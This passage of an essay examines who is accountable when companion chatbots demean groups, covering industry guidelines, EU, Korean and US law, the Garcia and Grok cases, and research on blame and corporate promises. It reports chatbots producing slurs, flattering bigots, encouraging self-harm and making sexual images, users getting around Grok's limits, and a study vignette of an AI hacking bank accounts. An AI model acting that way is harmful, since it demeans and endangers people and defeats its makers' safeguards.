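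Remedies are harder, because the people a remark demeans are often absent. The OECD's options include compensation, medical or psychological care, apologies, and changes that stop the harm from recurring. If Wren insulted a Muslim student directly, Fernhill could apologise to her and refund her subscription. If Wren agreed with another student that immigrants are lazy, no particular immigrant could claim a loss, but Fernhill could still send that student a correction. Fernhill should also accept complaints from people who don't use the app, since an immigrant may know about Wren only from a screenshot.

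### What the industry's own rules require

Companies have written rules that deal with chatbots more directly than the OECD does. KISO, the self-regulation body of South Korea's internet companies, adopted a chatbot guideline in August 2023 and called it the first of its kind from a private body. Scatter Lab took part in KISO's committee on new technology, along with Naver and Kakao, the country's two largest technology companies.

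The guideline's five principles are human dignity, privacy, diversity, transparency and responsibility. Under it, developers should reduce bias and discrimination as far as is technically feasible and take care that their chatbots don't use inappropriate language. "Technically feasible" is a weak condition, because a company can nearly always delay or cancel a release, however hard the bias is to remove.

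KISO also expects users to behave well, and suggests that a chatbot warn abusive users or block them temporarily. This would have helped with some of what happened to Luda. But KISO has no rule about a character's sex, age or looks, so a company could give its chatbot a persona that invites abuse and then punish users for abusing it. Scatter Lab's own checklist doesn't cover the persona either.

KISO asks companies to tell users before a conversation begins that they are talking to a chatbot. It makes an exception where not telling them would have a more meaningful effect, and mentions counselling and calming people with dementia. A patient with dementia is less able than most people to find out the truth, so a company should need a better reason than usual to keep it from her, and probably her family's consent, even though she may well be happier believing she is talking to a nurse.

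OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an early 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec. They include avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups, not engaging in abuse, and upholding fairness. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, explains that the rules are now organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

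According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the people a model's actions affect and following relevant social norms. The people affected would include the immigrants discussed in Dalia's conversation, who took no part in it. Following social norms is less reliable because the norms may themselves be prejudiced, which is also a problem for Carroll's account of corporate responsibility.

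KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, so that style depends more on what users prefer. Companies that build on OpenAI's models direct their own applications within its limits. A provider like Fernhill therefore decides much of its chatbot's character.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets providers give Claude another name and personality. But they can't have it demean users in ways the users wouldn't want, or help with illegal discrimination against them. These protections are for the user. When a user talks about a group of people, Claude should weigh fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable people against other values, such as creative freedom. This flexibility helps a novelist who needs a bigot's dialogue, but it makes the model's answer harder to predict.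 Anthropic is stricter than KISO about identity, since Claude must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI argues that publishing such rules helps people "identify, question, and address fairness concerns". This is an advantage over Meta's internal manual, which the public saw only because Reuters obtained it. But the documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So Fernhill couldn't answer a complaint about Wren by pointing to its developer's document, and it would still have to run its own tests. It would have some help, since OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* (2026) that it offers moderation tools to companies that build on its models. OpenAI also warns that anyone who breaks its rules may lose access.

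### Should the rules be this loose?

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, was disappointed with the guidance. It praises the practical advice and the insistence that companies involve the people they affect. But it objects that the guidance doesn't list the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment, or give detailed examples of them. According to Petterson, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD made a similar complaint and called the approach "risk-agnostic".

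The criticism also applies to personas. The OECD's examples include a chatbot that recommends self-harm and a welfare system that makes biased decisions, but not a character that demeans a group. Fernhill could follow all six steps, concentrate on the harms in the examples and never test Wren for prejudice. A large company would probably think of prejudice anyway, but a small one may treat the examples as a complete list, which the OECD warns against.

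The OECD's defenders can reply that any list would soon be out of date. Abelson and Bijelic point out that countries define risk management differently and that knowledge of the risks is still changing. A general method can stay useful as that knowledge changes, and a company can use it in many countries. The OECD also planned to add online examples for particular uses, which it can revise more easily than an agreement among dozens of governments.

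KISO gives a different reason for voluntary rules. It worries that governments will prevent good uses of an early technology from emerging if they regulate it with only its dangers in mind. Its committee chair, Jae-shin Lee, adds that self-regulation is quicker and more flexible. Both points have some merit for a firm like Fernhill, which could rewrite its test set in a week but might wait years for a legislature to amend a statute. A detailed law might also have required Fernhill to install a filter when it needed to delete three words from a prompt.

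Abelson and Bijelic also argue that responsible companies earn trust, which gives them a competitive edge. This is the same argument as Carroll's business case, and it gives Fernhill little reason to be careful if students prefer a companion that always agrees with them.

Scatter Lab's record is also discouraging. It was taking part in KISO's committee by 2023 but didn't set up a dedicated safety team until November 2026. One company's failure doesn't show the guideline achieved nothing, and Scatter Lab might have done worse without it. But KISO lets its members apply the guideline as they see fit and withhold their operating policies as trade secrets.

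The arguments for flexibility are strongest for methods. Nobody knows the best way to stop a companion chatbot from agreeing with a bigot, so a rule requiring a specific method would probably require the wrong one. The arguments are much weaker for letting companies decide whether to test at all, or whether to tell anyone the results.

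## Which of these obligations does the law enforce?

Fernhill would probably break no law in the European Union, South Korea or the United States if it released Wren without testing it for prejudice. It would be in far more legal trouble if Wren leaked users' messages, made sexual pictures of them or encouraged a teenager to harm himself.

Privacy is one obligation the law enforces. South Korea's regulator fined Scatter Lab for misusing people's messages, while the slurs its chatbot Luda used went unpunished. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million for using customers' data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages. Neither regulator had to prove harm, because misusing the data was already illegal. Dalia's remark about immigrants, by contrast, may well be legal.

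### Prejudice in European law

The EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia requires every member country to make it a crime to publicly incite hatred or violence against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or origin. Grok praised Hitler in public, but Dalia made her remark to one customer in a private chat, and calling people lazy falls well short of incitement. The Framework Decision does not cover sex, sexual orientation or disability. Many countries' own laws go further, so Luda's remark about lesbians might be a crime in one country and not in another.

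Intention is a bigger obstacle, because the Framework Decision covers only intentional conduct. It makes a company liable when one of its leaders commits the offence for its benefit, or fails to supervise an employee who does. Either way, prosecutors need a human offender, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at xAI meant Grok to praise Hitler. The Paris investigation of Grok's post about Auschwitz may show how far prosecutors can get around this obstacle, since France also has a law against denying the Holocaust.

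A company can break discrimination law without intending to, but the law mostly concerns how it treats its own customers and staff. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids companies from giving people worse service because of their race or ethnic origin. It also forbids harassment, which includes creating a "degrading, humiliating or offensive environment" for someone. A Roma customer whom Dalia insulted over his origin might have a claim against Fernhill, but the immigrants she called lazy in somebody else's conversation would not.

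A statement can sometimes count as discrimination even without an identified victim. A director of Feryn, a Belgian door company, said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. But the director was announcing whom his company would exclude from a job. The ruling might apply to Dalia if she said that Fernhill didn't want immigrants as customers, but calling them lazy doesn't exclude them from anything.

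### The EU's case over Grok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, offers a better route in principle. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These include harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. So the European Commission, which enforces these rules, could object to a platform's careless handling of prejudice without finding a victim, a guilty employee or even an illegal remark.

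The European Commission opened proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report first. The announcement mentions sexually explicit images, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being, but not the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

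The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) described it as a test of the whole law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X had by then published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. She also found that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Her argument about the reports is convincing, because the duty to assess risks would mean very little if X could choose which parts of its service to assess.

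The Grok case is unlikely to end quickly. In December 2025 the Commission ruled against X in a different case, which it had opened two years earlier. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the findings concerned X's register of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a provisional view on scam advertisements, 31 months after the Commission had opened proceedings. At that pace, a provisional view on Grok would come in August 2028. X could then read the file and reply, and the Commission would consult a board of national regulators before deciding. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

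Vergnolle asks what the Commission can achieve against more contested harms if it can't act effectively against child abuse images, whose illegality is least in doubt. This is a fair worry about prejudice, one of the most contested harms. The DSA would not make a chatbot's rude opinion illegal, but it would require X to find out how often Grok demeans people and take reasonable measures. X could argue at length about what is reasonable.

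Most chatbots are also outside these rules. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can reach an AI tool built into a covered platform, as Grok is, but not similar tools outside its scope. The Commission extended that scope on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Dalia doesn't search the web, and Fernhill will never have the 45 million European users required for designation. A very large companion service where customers publish characters might count as a platform, but the Commission has designated none.

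### Prejudice in South Korea

South Korea, Luda's home country, has no general law against discrimination, although legislators have proposed one repeatedly since 2007. Its National Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination in jobs and services but can only recommend a remedy. The country's criminal laws against insult and defamation protect people whom a listener could identify. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a politician's crude remark about female television announcers was not a criminal insult, because the group was too large for the remark to damage each woman's reputation. The same reasoning would probably apply to a remark about lesbians, who are a much larger group.

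In December 2025, the National Assembly extended the Network Act, the main law on internet services, to cover content that incites violence or discrimination against people on grounds such as race, sex or disability. This could matter for a chatbot that posts in public, as Grok does. It is much less clear that the law would apply to an answer one user receives in private, or that "I hate them, they are creepy" would count as incitement.

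### The First Amendment and Section 230

In the United States, a law against prejudiced remarks could be challenged under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict speech because it disapproves of the opinion. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not refuse to register a band's name as a trademark merely because it disparaged an ethnic group. There are exceptions for threats and incitement to imminent lawbreaking, but "immigrants are lazy" is neither. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Fernhill would still be free to rewrite Dalia.

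It is less certain that a chatbot's words count as speech at all. Companies can argue that they shape a character's voice as an editor shapes a magazine. Critics reply that nobody at the company chose a given sentence or knew of it before the user did, so it expresses no one's view. That reply is strong, but companies have a better argument based on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without assuming that its foreign publishers had any rights. If that reasoning covers chatbots, users could have a right to read what a chatbot writes even though the chatbot itself has no right to free speech.

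Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a separate defence. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", so if a Facebook user defames someone, that person can sue the user but not Facebook. A company loses this protection for anything it helped to create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

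A chatbot company can argue that Section 230 protects it because its model only rearranges what other people have written and the user's prompt determined the answer. This defence may work when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it is weak for Dalia, whose replies are mostly new sentences. A customer wrote the description of Uncle Ray, the bigoted landlord, so Section 230 probably protects Fernhill for displaying it, but Fernhill's service helped to create every insult that Ray has produced since. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, though the Supreme Court has yet to rule on the question.

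Even without a defence, a company is liable only if Dalia's remark broke a law. Defamation law protects particular people, so immigrants as a group couldn't sue under it. Even an individual may lose. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

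### What users must be told

Legislators have had an easier time with the narrower question of whether users know a chatbot is artificial. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 243 all now require some form of disclosure.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
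| Who must comply | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Businesses offering generative or "high-impact" AI | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Disclosure | That the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | That the service uses AI, with labels on what it generates | That the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could take it for human |
| Extra protection in these provisions for companion users | None | None | A procedure for suicidal users. Known minors also get a reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content |
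| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | Users may sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The transparency duty is meant to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It falls on whoever offers the system under their own name, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Fernhill would therefore have to tell users that Dalia is an AI, no later than their first interaction with her, even if it rented her model and had no office in Europe. The guidelines aren't binding, but they are the best evidence of how regulators will read the Act.

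The only other exception in the EU's rule is for certain police systems. KISO's suggestion that a chatbot might calm a patient with dementia by not disclosing that it is a chatbot would therefore be risky in Europe, unless someone could show that the patient already knew. The maximum fine is also lower for small companies than the table suggests, because the lower of the two limits applies to them. If Fernhill had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000.

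California's SB 243 goes further because legislators were concerned about suicide. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the procedure on its website. From July 2027, it must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A user who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

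Fernhill could comply with all three laws without changing Dalia's temperament. A notice that she is artificial is worth having, but it does little about prejudice. The experiment in The Star suggested that even a warning that a chatbot is biased may not protect its users much. Under SB 243, an immigrant could sue over a missing notice that injured him, but not over Dalia's attitude toward immigrants.

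### The Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking with characters on Character.AI, mainly one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app's defective design and the company's failure to warn of its dangers had contributed to her son's death.

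The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would offer a remedy. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue.

The companies mainly argued that the characters' words were protected speech. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. She also ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She kept Google in the case because Garcia had alleged that it supplied part of the technology and knowingly helped. She dismissed one claim, that the company had intentionally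 inflicted emotional distress.

In her ruling, Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google was responsible. She did not settle the speech question either, and could have returned to it with more evidence. She did not rule on Section 230 because the companies had not raised it in their motion. Other courts need not follow her ruling, because she is a trial judge.

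Her distinction between the app's design and its ideas is the part most relevant to prejudice, and it is hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly design, while a remark that immigrants are lazy looks like an idea. But Dalia made the remark because Fernhill had told her to be easy to please, and a lawyer could reasonably call that instruction a design choice. Even if a judge agreed, product liability normally compensates people for physical injury or damaged property, and the immigrants had suffered neither.

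### Settlements and a bankruptcy

The case never reached trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The families were entitled to choose money and an end to the litigation over years of appeals, but the settlement left no ruling for others to rely on. Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, so the suits may have helped change the product before the settlement.

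No court seems to have held a chatbot company liable for a death so far. In June 2026 Stan counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI alone. That month Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Its attorney general wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. These claims are unproven, and causation will often be the hardest part to prove, because someone who dies by suicide may have been ill, bullied or grieving long before using the chatbot.

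Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI laws, reports that Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a licence to the technology and was hiring much of the staff. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

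Bankruptcy changes what an injured person can recover. Suits against the bankrupt company normally stop, and the claimants join the queue of creditors. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs come first, and people with unproven injury claims come near the end. Suppose a sale brings in $32 million, those first in line take $12 million, and the remaining claims total $200 million. Each remaining claimant would get ten cents on the dollar, however badly the company had behaved.

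Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a court can also let a buyer take the business free of old claims. The characters could then keep talking to users while the people they had harmed shared what was left of the sale price. The buyer would have to obey SB 243, but it might not be bound by every promise the old company made.

If a company goes bankrupt, claimants may still be able to collect from other sources, such as insurance or a solvent co-defendant. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 Purdue Pharma ruling, a bankruptcy court normally can't protect a company that isn't bankrupt, such as Google, from claimants who don't agree. This makes Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case more important than it looked at the time. The risk that a young company can't pay also weakens the argument that companies can safely release a persona first and pay for any damage later.

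### Sexualised images and two states' suits

Legislators have acted fastest on sexual images of real people. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including ones made by AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In July 2026 the EU went further and banned some of the systems that make such images. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

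The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company obviously breaks the rule if it sells an app for this purpose. It can also break it with a general chatbot if three conditions hold:

- The images are a reasonably foreseeable result of the system's design, training or features.
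- Users can produce them repeatedly without significant technical changes.
- The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it has seen or heard about.

This comes close to the moral argument that a company should prevent what it can foresee and correct what it can control. xAI would also find it hard to defend such a case by blaming its users, because the company must allow for foreseeable misuse. But the wording is so narrow that it might not cover the picture of the MP Jess Asato in a bikini, and almost certainly wouldn't cover the one of her in a kitchen.

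On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the allegations, most of them from Virginia's complaint. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and sold a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Grok's published instructions allegedly told it to "assume good intent" and not to take "teenage" or "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. After an outcry in January, the companies restricted the image tools to paying users, which Virginia argues only made the abuse profitable. It also alleges that users traded ways around the remaining limits and that the companies were slow to block these workarounds.

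SpaceXSI replied that such material is "abhorrent", that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that people who try to make the material should face prosecution. It has sued at least three users. The suits against the companies are less than two weeks old and draw heavily on news reports, and no court has tested the evidence yet. The allegations about the published instructions should be the easiest to check. Virginia will probably need internal documents to prove its claim that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users.

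Both states are relying on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers. Virginia says the companies falsely claimed to have effective safeguards, and that X made misleading statements in January about stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations would cost $250 million. Consumer protection law is poorly suited to the harm, because the women in the pictures may never have been customers. But it lets the states challenge what the companies said about their product, which is easier than asking a court to restrict Grok's output.

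The same approach could apply to prejudice. An attorney general could sue Fernhill for advertising monthly tests that never happened, without asking a judge whether Dalia's remark about immigrants was lawful. But this kind of enforcement only works when a company has made a promise, so it may lead companies to promise less.

### Should there be a statutory duty of care?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires this. The group points out that large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It adds that even if the big companies behave well, teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards, and a statute would apply to those apps too. It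 cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, 24% of them daily.

Opponents can answer that a duty of care already exists. Garcia's negligence claim survived without a new statute, and courts can develop the rules case by case as they learn what chatbots do. A vague duty would also push companies to block anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including a teenager's questions about sexuality or depression. To treat minors differently, a company must identify them, which may mean collecting identity documents from everyone. A large company can afford a department to handle all this, but Fernhill can't.

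The first objection is the weakest. An ordinary negligence suit comes after the injury, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the company may have little money left by then. The objection about size has merit, but a legislature can ask less of small firms, as the EU did by setting lower fines for them.

The worry about speech is the most serious, and the First Amendment gives it legal force in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court said the state was making companies give opinions on harmful content and act as its censors. A duty to test a chatbot for self-harm advice and publish the results might meet the same objection. Congress could reduce this legal risk by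 limiting the duty to features such as age checks, reminders and referrals to a crisis line.

A duty of care that covered prejudice would be much harder to defend. Courts can easily identify a death, and they can usually recognise a sexual image made without consent. They would have far more trouble deciding whether Dalia had demeaned immigrants or merely argued for having fewer of them, and a government that disliked that argument could call it demeaning. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by requiring large providers to measure how their chatbots treat different groups, without limiting what the chatbots may say. The EU's platform law already allows something like that for the few services it covers. In the United States, even a requirement to measure might be open to legal challenge.

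## How can outsiders tell whether a company has taken responsibility?

No law requires Fernhill to explain why Dalia called immigrants lazy, so outsiders mostly have to judge the company by what it chooses to tell them. A responsibility claim is a company's public statement about what went wrong, who was at fault and what it will change. Researchers have classified these statements, measured how the public reacts to them, and compared companies' promises with what they did later.

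### Five ways to answer an accusation

The best-known classification comes from the communication scholar William Benoit. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) starts from the idea that an accusation has two parts: the company is responsible for an act, and the act is offensive. A company can dispute either part, or accept both and try to make amends.

| Strategy | What the company does | What Fernhill might say about Dalia |
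|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the charge or blames somebody else | "A customer faked that screenshot." |
| Evading responsibility | Pleads provocation, ignorance, accident or good intentions | "Nobody could have known the model would say this." |
| Reducing offence | Plays the act down, praises itself, attacks the accuser or compensates the victim | "It was one remark among millions of kind ones." |
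| Corrective action | Repairs the damage or promises to prevent a repeat | "We have deleted 'easy to please' from the prompt." |
| Apology, which Benoit calls mortification | Confesses and asks for forgiveness | "We built a character that agrees with bigots, and we are sorry." |

Real statements usually mix these. Microsoft's apology for Tay, for example, also evaded some responsibility by pleading that no company could predict every misuse.

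Benoit was advising companies on how to save their reputations, and for that purpose he thinks "perceptions are more important than reality". He still says a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, because that is right and because a false denial can do great damage if the truth comes out. He concedes that an apology may invite lawsuits. He is also wary of scapegoating. Exxon blamed the ship's captain for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but Exxon had hired him and given him the ship. The same objection applies to xAI, which blamed lone employees.

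Experiments differ on which strategy best protects a reputation. *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five in one crisis over a harmful product, and reducing offence did best. In *No Excuses*, Bagley, Stein and colleagues argue for apology and corrective action instead.

Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested how people react when a company blames its users for a chatbot's failure. They had 586 Americans read a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. Participants then read a reply in which the airline blamed its customers, either with or without expressing sympathy for them. When the story had blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developers, the airline's reputation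 averaged 3.46 on a seven-point scale after the reply without sympathy and 4.29 after the sympathetic one.

Both replies denied responsibility, and the sympathetic one did nothing to repair the harm. The experiment did not test an apology, so it can't show whether honesty would have served the airline better. But it shows that a company can win back some goodwill with kind words alone, so public forgiveness is poor evidence that the company has taken responsibility.

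### What a name does to blame

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) tested whether people think worse of a company when an employee makes a mistake or when software does. In one experiment, 157 American adults read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had promised to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Some read that managers had designed the advertisement, and others read that algorithms had. All of them could then donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the retailer. Those who read about algorithms gave an average of 20.7 cents, compared with 7.8 cents in the manager group.

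Another experiment, in which 251 people read about a safety defect in Fiat Chrysler cars, suggests a reason. Participants thought software was less capable than employees of things like planning and telling right from wrong. They also blamed software less for the harm (4.53 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and thought better of the company when software caused it. The lower blame explained only part of their better opinion of the company.

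Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi then gave the software a human name. They told 372 people that an investment firm had lost its customers' money through an error, and varied who had made the error. Participants rated the firm and said how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate to a food charity through the firm.

| Who made the error | Average attitude to the firm (higher is better) | Average donation |
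|---|---|---|
| A financial algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| A financial algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| A financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

The name alone removed most of the advantage of blaming software, and the remaining differences between Charles and the manager could easily be due to chance. People were also less forgiving of software that learns from data, does work that calls for personal judgement, or interacts with customers. Dalia does all three, so this evidence suggests Fernhill could expect little leniency on the grounds that she is a machine.

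These experiments predate ChatGPT, and some later work with chatbots contradicts both of their findings. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, reports three experiments on failed restaurant bookings and doctors' appointments, with a total of 641 participants. Customers were more inclined to avoid a brand after a chatbot had failed them than after a person had, and a humanlike chatbot did less damage than a mechanical one.

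The results may differ because the investment firm's critics had read about a company's mistake, while these customers were dealing with a service that didn't work. Someone may avoid a useless booking system without blaming anybody. Most people who judge Fernhill over Dalia's remark would be reading about it, as in the earlier experiments. But nobody seems to have repeated those experiments with a companion chatbot that insults a group, so neither result settles how the public would divide the blame.

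A humanised chatbot might also draw blame away from its maker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could attribute failures to their AI "agent". Some people may accept this. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. But the story involved only those two parties, so the study didn't measure how much people would have blamed the company that built the system.

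According to Brooks, in *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan thinks, based on her results, that a company that gives software a name and a personality, as Microsoft did with Tay, should be more vigilant about errors. She also advises companies to publicise supervision by technology, but says of human supervision that "it may be wiser to not publicize it". Keeping human supervision quiet may help a company's reputation, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a person is watching the chatbot.

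### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" is the use of ethical promises to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing much. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against EU guidelines on AI that he had helped write, complaining that industry members had insisted on removing the term "red lines". Scatter Lab's ethics checklist is open to the same charge, because in it the company answered complaints about Lee Luda's persona with a promise to keep thinking about them.

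It is easy to accuse a company of making a cynical promise but hard to prove it, because cynical and sincere promises look alike when a company makes them. A good reply to the accusation is that even a cynical promise gives critics something to enforce. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) accepts that some corporate environmental commitments may turn out to be "greenwashing", but argues that employees can use even a commitment made for marketing as leverage.

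Courts can use companies' statements too. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The penalty was $375 million, at $5,000 per violation, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict may have little to do with personas, but it shows that companies can be penalized for false reassurances about safety.

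California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law doesn't cover demeaning characters, but a legislature could similarly fine companies for breaking their promises about them.

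Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise only if the promise is specific. If Fernhill announces that it takes fairness seriously, nobody can show that it has broken its word. Companies can also withdraw promises that become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause work if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

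### Scoring companies against their promises

Some promises are simple to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so.

Most promises need more interpretation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. It split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

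The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, Microsoft scored 73%, Meta 67% and Apple 13%. xAI was not among the companies. A missing point means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. The company may have kept it without saying so. Outsiders can give credit only for what they can see, and Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

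A company can also score well on a subject where it has seriously failed. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. The passages in its manual on romantic chats with children became public only the following August. Under the scoring rules, a company got credit for a constructive step even when its other conduct contradicted that step.

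The scoring barely covers prejudice. The seventh commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but the four questions drawn from it concern safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. None of the 30 questions is specifically about bias, so a company could have earned every point without testing how its chatbot talks about immigrants.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure what the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. In many frameworks, the company says it "may consider" an important step or will take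 it "as appropriate", so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise.

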